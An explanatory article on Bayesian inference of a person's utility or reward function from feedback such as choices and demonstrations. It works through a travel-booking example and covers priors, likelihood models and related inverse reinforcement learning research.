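# Learning an unknown utility function from a teacher's feedback by Bayesian updating

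## What the learner infers, and the rule it uses

Bayesian learning of a utility function lets an agent act on someone's behalf without knowing beforehand what that person wants. The agent, called the learner, starts with a set of guesses about the person's preferences and assigns each a probability. As it observes what the person says and does, it raises the probability of the guesses under which that behaviour was more likely. Economists have used the method to model shoppers who are unsure of their own tastes, and computer scientists have used it to build software that infers a goal from an expert's behaviour.

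A travel assistant, a program that books trips for one traveller, faces a small version of the problem. Every trip has two scores between 0 and 1, one for speed and one for cheapness. The traveller cares about both, in a proportion the assistant does not know. Write w for the weight on speed, a number from 0 to 1. Then

utility = w × speed + (1 − w) × cheapness

Say a train scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on cheapness, and a coach scores 0.3 and 0.8. If w is 0.8, the train is worth 0.76 to the traveller and the coach 0.40, so the assistant should book the train. If w is 0.2, the train is worth 0.34 and the coach 0.70. The two trips tie at w = 0.5.

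The formula is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A utility function that scores the single steps of a task is usually called a reward function. Each value of w gives a different utility function, and each one the learner considers possible is called a candidate. The traveller is the teacher, the person or program whose feedback carries information about the unknown utility function. A teaching signal is one observed piece of that feedback, such as a rating, a comparison, a demonstration, a correction or a command to stop. For example, if the assistant offers the train and the coach, the traveller's choice of the train is a teaching signal.

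### Bayes' rule for utility functions

The learner's probabilities over the candidates before it sees a signal are its prior. To use the signal it needs one more number per candidate, the likelihood, which is the probability that the teacher would give this signal if that candidate were the true one. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the signal:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

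Here u is a candidate and s the signal. P(u) is the prior, P(s | u) the likelihood and P(u | s) the posterior. The denominator P(s) is the evidence, the probability of the signal averaged over all candidates, with the prior as the weights:

P(s) = sum over all candidates u of P(s | u) × P(u)

Dividing by the evidence makes the posterior sum to one. The evidence is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their order, and Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) remark in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* that one can generally ignore it.

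The likelihood is the probability of the feedback given a utility function, and the posterior is the probability of the utility function given the feedback. Newcomers often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with mortality figures. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but about 8% of Americans aged 75 or older died that year. Similarly, if a traveller who loves speed picks the train four times in five, someone who picks the train does not necessarily have a four-in-five chance of loving speed, because that chance also depends on the prior.

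Suppose the assistant considers only two candidates, w = 0.8 (a speed-lover) and w = 0.2 (a saver), and gives each a prior of 0.5. Suppose also that the traveller picks the trip with the higher utility 80% of the time. If the traveller picks the train, the likelihood of that pick is 0.8 for the speed-lover and 0.2 for the saver. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the posterior for the speed-lover is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8.

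The same calculation is shorter in odds. For two candidates u₁ and u₂,

P(u₁ | s) / P(u₂ | s) = [P(u₁) / P(u₂)] × [P(s | u₁) / P(s | u₂)]

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The evidence has cancelled. Even prior odds times 0.8/0.2 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1 for the speed-lover, which is the 0.8 found above.

Odds also separate the strength of the signal from the learner's prior beliefs. If the assistant had started out thinking savers were nine times as common as speed-lovers, the pick would still multiply the odds of a speed-lover by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. Two people with different priors can therefore agree on how strong a signal is and still disagree about the conclusion.

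A signal carries no information when its likelihood ratio is 1, as when the traveller picks at random. The ratio is also 1 when a reliable traveller chooses between the train and a slower, more expensive train, because both candidates rank those two the same way. If the assistant assumes that the traveller never makes a mistake, a single choice of the train reduces the saver's probability to zero, and no later signal can raise it.

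### Several signals

The posterior after one signal serves as the prior for the next. If the traveller, offered a flight and a night bus, again picks the option that the speed-lover would prefer and the saver would not, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94%. The assistant could instead have waited and processed both picks together. Their joint likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the speed-lover and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the saver, and the ratio is again 16. In general, after n signals,

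P(u | s₁, …, sₙ) is proportional to P(u) × P(s₁ | u) × … × P(sₙ | u)

and since multiplication does not depend on order, neither does the answer. One pick each way returns the assistant to even odds.

This product is correct only if the signals are independent given the utility function, meaning that once w is known, the first pick does not change the probability of the second. The picks can still be correlated while w is unknown, but only because they both depend on w. Before any feedback, the assistant expects the fast option in the second choice with probability 0.5. After seeing the train picked, it expects the fast option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

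In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) address inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. The teacher is an expert whose actions the learner observes in a series of situations. The paper assumes that the expert follows a stationary policy, a fixed rule for acting that does not change with time or with what happened earlier. The likelihood of the whole record is then the product of the likelihoods of the individual actions.

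Real teachers can violate the assumption that signals are independent given the utility function. A traveller does not answer by a fixed rule if they are still finding out what a night bus is like, or if they repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. In the worst case, the second answer copies the first. Once the first is known, the second then has probability 1 under both candidates, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. An assistant that still multiplies the odds reaches 16 to 1 by counting the same information twice. To correct this exactly, the learner replaces P(s₂ | u) with P(s₂ | s₁, u), the probability of the second signal given both the first signal and the utility function. Updating one signal at a time then still agrees with updating on all of them at once, but the learner needs a model of how the teacher's answers depend on each other.

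### Scale and constant

Adding 5 to the utility of every trip, or doubling every utility, leaves the traveller's preferences unchanged. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices among gambles meet four consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function, and that this function is unique except for a positive scale and an added constant. A learner that wrote the traveller's utility as a × speed + b × cheapness would therefore have many duplicates among its candidates. Weights of 4 and 1, for example, give the same preferences between trips, and between gambles over trips, as weights of 8 and 2. Requiring the weights to sum to one leaves only one version, in which the weight on speed is w = 0.8.

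The scale of each candidate utility function matters when the learner averages utilities across candidates to decide what to do. It would not matter if the learner only compared outcomes under one candidate at a time. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) gives an example with two equally probable candidates. Under the first, option 1 is worth 2 and option 2 is worth 4. Under the second, option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 0. Option 1 averages 1.5 and option 2 averages 2, so the learner chooses option 2. Multiplying the second candidate's utilities by three leaves its preferences unchanged but raises option 1's average to 2.5, so the learner chooses option 1 instead.

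Someone has to decide how a unit of utility under one candidate compares with a unit under another. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed a condition that makes this easy. If all candidates have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, the best can be given the same number under every candidate, and likewise the worst. Houlding objects that candidates often differ on which outcomes are best and worst, as when one has the person preferring apples to bananas and another the reverse. His own method asks the person to compare pairs, each made of an outcome and a possible set of tastes, using gambles between the best pair and the worst. It covers more cases, but he admits that it requires the person to rank choices nobody could carry out, since people can't pick their own tastes.

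The travel example satisfies Boutilier's condition because a trip that scores 1 on both measures has utility 1 whatever w is, and a trip that scores 0 on both has utility 0. This assumes that a perfect trip matters as much to a speed-lover as to a saver, which the traveller's preferences among trips cannot confirm.

### Where the idea came from

In the first version, from the 1970s, the teacher and the learner are the same person. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot noticed that ordinary decision theory lets a decision maker revise probabilities in the light of new information, but not utilities. They proposed treating a person's own utility function as uncertain, so that she can learn about it from experience, and set out the idea again in *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987). In Houlding's example, someone who has never eaten a banana has only a prior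 over how much she will like one.

Cyert and DeGroot thought this could also explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that no fixed utility function can reproduce. Houlding seems right to object that the explanation works only if merely being offered two lotteries teaches people something about their tastes. He finds more evidence of such learning in shopping data. Erdem and Keane studied detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than one in which they buy whatever currently looks best. Houlding also insists that a person's true preferences stay fixed while her beliefs about them change. The same assumption applies to the travel assistant, where w is a fixed number.

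Around 2000 the learner became separate from the person whose utilities were being learned. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) had a computer hold a probability distribution over a patient's utilities and update it from her answers to questions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used observed actions instead of answers, and inferred reward functions instead of utilities. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses their formulation. Its posterior is p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D), where r is the reward function and D is the expert's demonstrations.

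Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, came to the idea from a worry about very capable machines. A reinforcement learner, an agent built to maximise a reward it receives, has that reward as its goal, and Dewey argued that this goal does not match human ones. He proposed "value learners" instead, agents that maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. In simplified notation, the agent takes the action a for which this quantity is largest:

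sum over h of P(h | past, a) × [ sum over u of P(u | h) × u(h) ]

Each h is a complete history of the agent's observations and actions, including future ones. The first factor is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a. The term in brackets is the average utility of the history across the candidate utility functions, weighted by each candidate's probability given the whole history. The agent therefore judges each possible future by what it would have learned about the right utility function by the end of it, and its actions can affect what it learns.

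The formula does not specify P(u | h). In a related note, Dewey specifies it for an agent that trusts its programmers completely. If they have said that cake is better than death, a utility function that ranks the two that way has probability 1, and if they have said the opposite, it has probability 0. For less extreme cases, he lists open questions, including how to represent the set of utility functions, how to define their probabilities, and whether a "correct" utility function is one that is true or one that humans believe. Bayes' rule answers part of this by expressing P(u | h) in terms of a prior and a likelihood for each signal, which are easier to argue about separately.

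### One fitted function or a distribution

Most systems that learn from human judgements today use a simpler method than Bayesian updating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to the feedback and then train the agent's policy to score well on it. The first step typically produces one reward function, the one that best fits the feedback.

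For the travel assistant, the best-fitting candidate is w = 0.8 both after one pick of the train and after five. But between the first pick and the fifth, the posterior odds rise from 4:1 to 1,024:1, and the chance that the traveller is a saver drops from 20% to about 0.1%. An assistant that kept only the best-fitting candidate would lose this information, and would buy a non-refundable ticket as readily after one pick as after five.

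More data closes that gap only where the data can distinguish between the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps returning to one state. The next move from there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4, or to either of two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value the first state, or may be returning to it for another chance at the second or the third. At least three kinds of reward function explain this behaviour, and a method that returns a single answer leaves out the others. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an earlier single-answer algorithm, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, returns the peak of the posterior under one particular prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. When a posterior has several peaks, the highest can be a poor summary of it.

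Kaufmann and colleagues point out that fitting a single reward function lets developers apply standard supervised learning techniques directly and evaluate the reward model in isolation. A full posterior over the reward functions a large neural network can express is infeasible to compute, so Bayesian methods approximate it, and some track a smaller quantity instead. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) models uncertainty about the probability that a person would prefer one response to another, and approximates the posterior with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over values from 0 to 1.

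## Choosing the candidates and the prior

Before the travel assistant can use Bayes' rule, its designers must decide which utility functions get nonzero probability. So far the assistant has considered two, w = 0.8 and w = 0.2. Allowing every w from 0 to 1 would cover more travellers, but only those who like both speed and low prices. Someone who takes slow trains for the scenery has a negative weight on speed, and someone who cares about legroom needs a third weight.

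### Kinds of candidate set

Designers usually pick one of five kinds of candidate set. The broader kinds leave out fewer people's utility functions but tend to need more feedback and computation.

| Candidate set | What it can express | Feedback it needs | Cost of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | Only the functions on the list | Often a handful of choices | One multiplication per candidate per signal |
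| Weights on known features | Any weighted sum of those features | Grows with the number of features | Low for a few weights |
| One number per state | Any reward function over a finite set of states | Grows with the number of states | High beyond small tasks |
| Gaussian process | Curved functions of the features | Moderate, if similar outcomes have similar utilities | Grows with the cube of the number of observations |
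| Neural network | Almost any function, even of raw images | Usually the most | Approximation only |

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a short list of candidates for a task much like the travel assistant's. A user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's weight on each is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. That makes at most 5⁴ = 625 candidates, few enough for a program to update the probability of each one exactly. Even when one of the five picks is random, the posterior mostly recovers by the last round. But the list grows quickly as features are added, and ten features with five possible weights each would give about 9.8 million candidates.

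Continuous weights avoid the list. The candidates then have the form

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

where s is a state (a situation the teacher can be in), a is an action, and each φ is a feature, a measured property of taking that action there. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the usual approximation when a task has very many states, since the learner has only k unknowns however many states there are. Sometimes the update is very cheap. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), the learner turns a remark such as "Good job" into a sentiment score and starts from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior over the weights. The posterior is then Gaussian too, and a short formula gives it exactly.

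Someone still has to choose the features. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes that feature weights are few and easy to interpret but that good features are hard to design by hand, and proposes learning some of the features along with the weights. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) shows the problem with using too few features. In its example, a robot launches a ball at targets, and the teacher may value the targets in any pattern. A weighted sum of launch speed and angle is always highest at an extreme of each, so it can't express a preference for a target in the middle. A curved function of speed and angle can express that preference without the several extra features a weighted sum would need.

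A Gaussian process is a prior over such curved functions. It treats the utilities of any set of outcomes as jointly Gaussian, usually with stronger correlations between more similar outcomes. Learning that the teacher likes one throw therefore raises the expected utility of similar throws.

Giving each state its own free reward value avoids the need to design features, but leaves the learner little basis for generalising. An experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used eight-by-eight grids, each with 64 unknown rewards. Five demonstrations of five steps each could reach at most 25 squares, leaving the learner very unsure about the rest. When evaluated under the posterior, the truly best policy scored 64 on average, while a policy built from the posterior scored 112. The truly best policy scored lower because it did not try to avoid the uncertain squares.

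The same paper combined a neural network with a Gaussian process to learn two Atari games from screen images, using 20 demonstrations. Earlier Bayesian methods generally handled only finite sets of states or a few continuous dimensions. The new method scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for the best method that learns a single answer.

### Probability zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a candidate with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero after any signal. Evidence can overcome a small prior, however. Suppose the correct candidate starts at 1 in 1,000, and each pick the traveller makes is four times as likely under it as under the others. After five picks its odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. If it had started at zero, the learner would have divided all its confidence among the wrong candidates, no matter how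 many picks it saw.

Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to assign zero prior probability only to what is logically impossible. Designers can't fully follow it, because every row of the table except perhaps the last excludes many utility functions, but they can at least notice what they have excluded. For example, limiting w to values between 0 and 1 rules out anyone who prefers slow trains as completely as leaving that utility function off a list would, even though the limits look like a harmless convention.

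### What "uniform" means

A designer with no idea what the traveller wants might treat all candidates alike. The result depends on how the designer writes the candidates down. Spreading probability evenly over w from 0 to 1 gives a 50% chance that w is above 0.5, which is where the train beats the coach. But the designer could equally well describe a traveller by the ratio

r = w / (1 − w)

which measures how many times as much speed counts as cheapness. The ratio has no upper limit, and an even spread over an infinite range has no finite total, so suppose the designer stops at 10. The train beats the coach when r is above 1, and an even spread from 0 to 10 gives that a probability of 90%. The chance that speed counts at least four times as much as cheapness is 60%, against 20% under the even spread over w.

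The difference remains after feedback. Suppose the traveller picks the coach, and picks the better trip 80% of the time as before. The assistant whose designer used w now gives the train a 20% chance of being better. The assistant whose designer used r has odds of 9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25 to 1 in favour of the train, so it still gives the train a 69% chance. A third designer could use the ratio of cheapness to speed, and that assistant would start out 90% sure that the coach is better.

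A density is converted from one description to the other by multiplying it by the rate at which the old quantity changes with the new one. Since w = r/(1 + r), a uniform density over w becomes the density 1/(1 + r)² over r, which is highest at zero and falls steeply as r grows. No prior is uniform under every description, so the designer has to say which quantity should be uniform and why.

A uniform prior over utility functions can also make some decisions more likely to be best than others. If we add a slower train that scores 0.65 on speed and 0.55 on cheapness, it is the best of the three trips only when w is between about 0.42 and 0.58. A uniform prior on w therefore gives it a one-in-six chance of being best, and gives each of the other two a five-in-twelve chance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward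 Centroids* that a popular prior in inverse reinforcement learning, which is uniform from −1 to 1 for every reward, makes one policy more likely than another to be optimal in some environments.

Their replacement limits how valuable states can be and how much worse an action can be than the best one, instead of limiting the rewards. All the policies an expert might demonstrate then start out equally likely, but the prior depends on the environment. A travel assistant using this kind of prior would revise its beliefs about a traveller's tastes whenever the railway added a train, which seems wrong for a belief about a person. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge the oddity and treat their prior as a mathematical tool. They also calculate the average of the reward functions the prior allows for an expert who always acts optimally. In the states the expert visits, that average is 1 for the action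 the expert took and 0 for every other. In their simulations, planning with this average mostly replayed the expert's actions, because a prior that contains no knowledge of what people want gives the learner little reason to do anything else.

### Priors for one number per state

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several informative priors. Under most of them, the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution, so the prior for a reward function is the product of the priors for each state's reward. The designer then has to choose the distribution.

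For a designer with no information, they suggest a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax, where Rmax is the largest reward considered possible. A constant prior over all real numbers avoids choosing Rmax, but it is not a true probability distribution and must be used with care, as a later section describes.

In many real problems most states matter very little. Ramachandran and Amir then recommend a Gaussian or a Laplace prior, both centred on zero:

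Gaussian: P(R(s) = r) is proportional to exp(−r² / 2σ²)
Laplace: P(R(s) = r) is proportional to exp(−|r| / σ)

The Laplace density has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than the Gaussian. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a reward falls within 0.1 of zero 13% of the time under the Laplace prior and 8% under the Gaussian. It falls more than 3 from zero 1.4% of the time under the Laplace prior and 0.3% under the Gaussian. The Laplace prior therefore suits a task with a few large rewards among many negligible ones. Under this prior, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the peak of the posterior.

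Such assumptions still matter when data are unlimited, because if two candidates give every signal the same probability, their odds stay where the prior put them. There can be many such candidates. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (2025) restates the result that, under one standard model of the expert, a learner that knows the expert's policy exactly can still assign any value to every state at each time step before the last and find a reward function that fits the policy. The paper narrows the choice by assuming that the rewards are sparse (mostly zero) or that the table of rewards has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of it.

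Planning tasks usually have a few goal states with high rewards and many states with low ones. For such tasks, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range from 0 to Rmax. Its density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/Rmax. About 20% of states then fall in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest. The density is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones, which only partly matches their description of these tasks. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would fit better.

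The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops independence. Ramachandran and Amir designed it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States with nearly the same facts are neighbours, and they probably have similar rewards. Once the agent has picked up the treasure, for example, it makes no difference whether the door is locked. The prior is

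P(R) proportional to exp(−J × sum over neighbours of R(s)R(s′) − H × sum over states of R(s))

J sets how strongly neighbours depend on each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With this sign convention, J must be negative for neighbours to tend to have similar rewards. For example, with J = −0.5 and H = 0, two neighbours whose rewards can each be +1 or −1 are e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to match as to differ.

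To test it, they generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones. The Ising prior did significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors, but they show this result only as a plot. They did not test how much accuracy the Ising prior loses in games where neighbouring states have unrelated rewards.

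Priors on rewards also interact with the rationality parameter, beta, which measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. In the usual model of a teacher, doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the behaviour unchanged, so feedback cannot determine both beta and the scale of the rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, fix the scale with a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one, as w and 1 − w do. Beta can then have its own prior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give it a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, and infer it together with the rewards.

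### Priors learned from other people

A learner that serves many people can base its prior for a new person on the utility functions it has already learned from others. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, did this with interviews of 51 women considering prenatal tests. An outcome combined five things: which test the woman had, whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, whether she lost the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she could have a later pregnancy. Dropping the very unlikely combinations left 66 outcomes. At the usual pace of about ten an hour, asking one woman about all of them would take more than six hours.

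Their model assumes that each person belongs to one of a few types, which nobody observes. Within each type, the weights in the utility function follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread. The prior for a new person is a mixture of these Gaussians, each counted in proportion to how common the type is. To fit the mixture, they alternate between estimating each woman's type and weights from the current Gaussians and recalculating the Gaussians from those estimates.

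Suppose 60% of the travel assistant's past customers are holidaymakers, with w close to 0.3, and 40% are business travellers, with w close to 0.9. The average w, 0.54, describes neither group. If a new customer picks the coach, the odds that they are a holidaymaker rise from 6:4 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. The assistant learns from this one pick that w is probably near 0.3, whereas with a uniform prior it would have learned only that w is probably below 0.5.

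For the prenatal data, the best model had three types, whose utility functions differed in structure. Chajewska and Koller rightly refuse to treat this as the true structure of the population. On artificial data with only three attributes, their method needed between 100 and 750 people to recover a moderately complicated structure when there was one type, and 1,000 to 5,000 to come close when there were two. The benefit of the prior is clearer, because on artificial data, estimates of a person's weights were closer to the truth with the fitted prior than without it. Chajewska and Koller also suggest using the model to spot people with unusual utility functions and ask them extra questions. Because a Gaussian prior is never zero, an unusual person's feedback can still overcome it, though this takes longer.

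Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also put a prior on the population's distribution, which lets them learn the population and the individuals at the same time. In simulations with 20 different tasks, their method outperformed one that assumed all the demonstrations came from one reward function, and the gap grew with more demonstrations.

Recent work on personalising language models uses other people's feedback to find the features themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the motive. If one user prefers formal answers and another casual ones, a single reward function fitted to both scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user. *LoRe* (2025) instead learns a small set of reward functions from many users' comparisons and then holds it fixed, so that a new user needs only a few examples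 to set the weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes user u's reward for response y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

where e(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the response, the columns of V are the shared directions and w_u holds the user's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates a new user's weights with a penalty on large ones, which amounts to finding the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If no combination of the shared directions matches what a new user wants, that user's utility function has a prior of zero.

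### Structure in human values

People care about far more than a learner will ever see them choose between. An objection to simple candidate sets on these grounds comes from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his behaviour that he would hate it. Yet anyone can predict this, even of a stranger, because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values. He concludes that values have a generative structure, in which people derive many of them from a few more basic ones. He writes the value of an outcome o as

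V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value from x, according to the person's own beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, or nothing if she is already immune. A flat utility function, which only lists a number for each outcome, can record that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A learner that uses one might decide that Miriam simply likes being vaccinated, and would have no reason to offer her another way of avoiding flu.

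This is a good objection to learning a separate number for every outcome, but it has less force against a reward function combined with a model of how actions lead to outcomes. With such a model, the learner can assign the reward to being free of flu and calculate the vaccine's value from it. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning with world models of this kind can represent the relation. However, the learner then needs to know what Miriam believes about vaccines, which is a harder requirement.

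Feature weights also generalise to outcomes nobody has seen, provided the features measure what people fundamentally care about. An assistant that knows w can value a new night ferry from its two scores. Features can include interactions between attributes. Chajewska and Koller write a utility function as a sum of parts that each depend on a few attributes, so one part can treat two attributes jointly. Four attributes with three values each give 81 outcomes, but 17 weights are enough to determine all their utilities if one part depends on the first attribute, another on the second and third, and another on the third and fourth. Purely additive utility functions, with one part per attribute, had rarely fitted earlier databases of people's utilities.

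Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, tested how far a plain weighted sum goes as an account of how people infer one another's preferences. They compared three forms for the utility of A units of one good and B of another:

weighted sum: αA + (1 − α)B
complements: min(αA, (1 − α)B)
Cobb–Douglas: A^α × B^(1 − α)

Complements are goods like bicycle wheels and frames, where more of one is useless without more of the other. With Cobb–Douglas goods, a balance is best, but more of either still helps. For each form, the prior on α was a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which has a broad peak at 0.5. A learner unsure of the form could also put a prior over the three forms.

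The 480 participants read about someone's choice between two bundles of goods and then judged which of two new bundles that person should take. In the seven scenarios without complements, the weighted sum's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.70 to 0.95. In the four with complements, the weighted sum reached only 0.23 to 0.74, while the complements form reached 0.69 to 0.87. These results support starting with weights and adding interactions where goods are clearly complements. The support is modest, because a rule that picks the bundle with more of the preferred good did about as well as the weighted sum in the seven scenarios without complements.

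### Priors over all programs

The candidates can include every computer program that assigns numbers to outcomes, which leaves almost nothing out. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Every utility function that a computer could calculate then starts with a weight above zero.

Considering such a broad set of programs can make learning slow. A program 100 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. If each pick favours it by four to one, it needs 50 picks to reach even odds. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language matters here much as the choice between w and r did above. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish.

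Some supporters of keeping AI systems uncertain about human utility functions point out that such a prior is easy to describe, but sceptics object that nobody has said how to update it on feedback. To do so, the learner needs the probability that the traveller would pick the train if a given program were the traveller's utility function. That requires deciding what the program takes as input, which might be a camera image, a sentence or the complete physical state of the world. The learner must then translate the train journey and the traveller's beliefs about it into that form. With feature weights, the two scores and w already give the utility of every trip, so the learner needs only a model of how the traveller chooses between trips to calculate the likelihood.

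## Writing down how likely each teaching signal is

So far the travel assistant has assumed that the traveller picks the better trip 80% of the time, however much better it is. This likelihood is crude because it treats two choices as equally reliable when one is between nearly identical trains and the other is between a direct flight and an overnight trip on three buses. It also doesn't cover star ratings, complaints or cancelled bookings. Each kind of signal needs its own formula, based on an assumption about what leads people to give it.

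### Comparisons and choices

The usual likelihood for a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose more reliably as the gap in utility grows:

P(A over B | u) = exp(β u(A)) / [exp(β u(A)) + exp(β u(B))]

β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the traveller picks at random, and when it is very high, the traveller almost always picks the better option. The formula equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])), so only the difference in utility between A and B matters.

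A beta of 3.85 reproduces the 80% for the choice between the train and the coach, where the speed-lover (w = 0.8) prefers the train by 0.36 and the saver (w = 0.2) prefers the coach by the same amount. The slower train from the previous section scores 0.65 on speed and 0.55 on cheapness. When it replaces the coach, the speed-lover prefers the fast train by only 0.13 and picks it 62% of the time, while the saver picks it 29%. Choosing the fast train therefore multiplies the odds that the teacher is a speed-lover by about 2.1 against the slower train, and by 4 against the coach.

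The same formula extends to a choice c from any set C of options:

P(c | u, C) = exp(β u(c)) / sum over all c′ in C of exp(β u(c′))

With all three trips on offer, it gives these probabilities:

| | Train | Slower train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-lover | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Saver | 13% | 33% | 54% |

If the traveller picks the slower train from this set, the odds between the two candidates do not change, but if the fast train is the only alternative, the same choice cuts the odds that the traveller is a speed-lover by almost half. The learner therefore has to know which options the traveller rejected as well as the one they chose.

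*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains where the exponential comes from. Suppose that better options are more likely, and that the ratio between the probabilities of two options is a function ψ of only their gap in utility, whatever else is on offer. If A is better than B by d₁, and B is better than C by d₂, the ratio of A to C must equal both ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) and ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd). The psychologist Duncan Luce used this argument in 1959. The flat 80% rule violates the requirement that ratios multiply. If it makes the best of three trips four times as likely as the second, and the second four times as likely as the third, the best should be 16 times as likely as the third, but the rule makes it only four times as likely when the traveller chooses between those two alone.

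The condition on ratios, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails when options resemble each other. If a second company starts an identical coach service, the formula lowers the speed-lover's chance of taking the train from 80% to 67%. But a traveller who doesn't care which company runs the coach would take the train as often as before. Pitis accepts this limit and offers the condition as a rule for designing agents, without claiming that people obey it.

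*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula differently, as the most random way of choosing that achieves a given average utility. The formula therefore assumes the least about the chooser beyond that average.

### Beta and the scale of utility

A learner cannot infer beta and the scale of utility separately from choices, because the formula depends only on their product. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this as being unable to tell a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from a highly irrational one playing for high stakes. A learner that assumes too high a beta will underestimate the scale of the utilities, and one that assumes too low a beta will overestimate it.

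Requiring the weights to sum to one fixes their scale, as with w and 1 − w in the travel example. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows how to calculate them. The learner fits one coefficient per feature with no limit on their sum, say 3.08 for speed and 0.77 for cheapness. The sum, 3.85, is beta, and dividing each coefficient by it gives the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

This only works if the options differ in enough ways. The train is 0.6 better than the coach on speed and 0.6 worse on cheapness, so however many picks the assistant sees between them, it can learn only the difference between the two coefficients, here 2.31. A traveller who cares only about speed (w = 1) but chooses less carefully (beta = 2.31) has the same difference, and would also take the train 80% of the time. Picks between the fast and the slower train can tell the two travellers apart, but the assistant would need thousands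 of such picks, because the travellers take the fast train 62% and 64% of the time.

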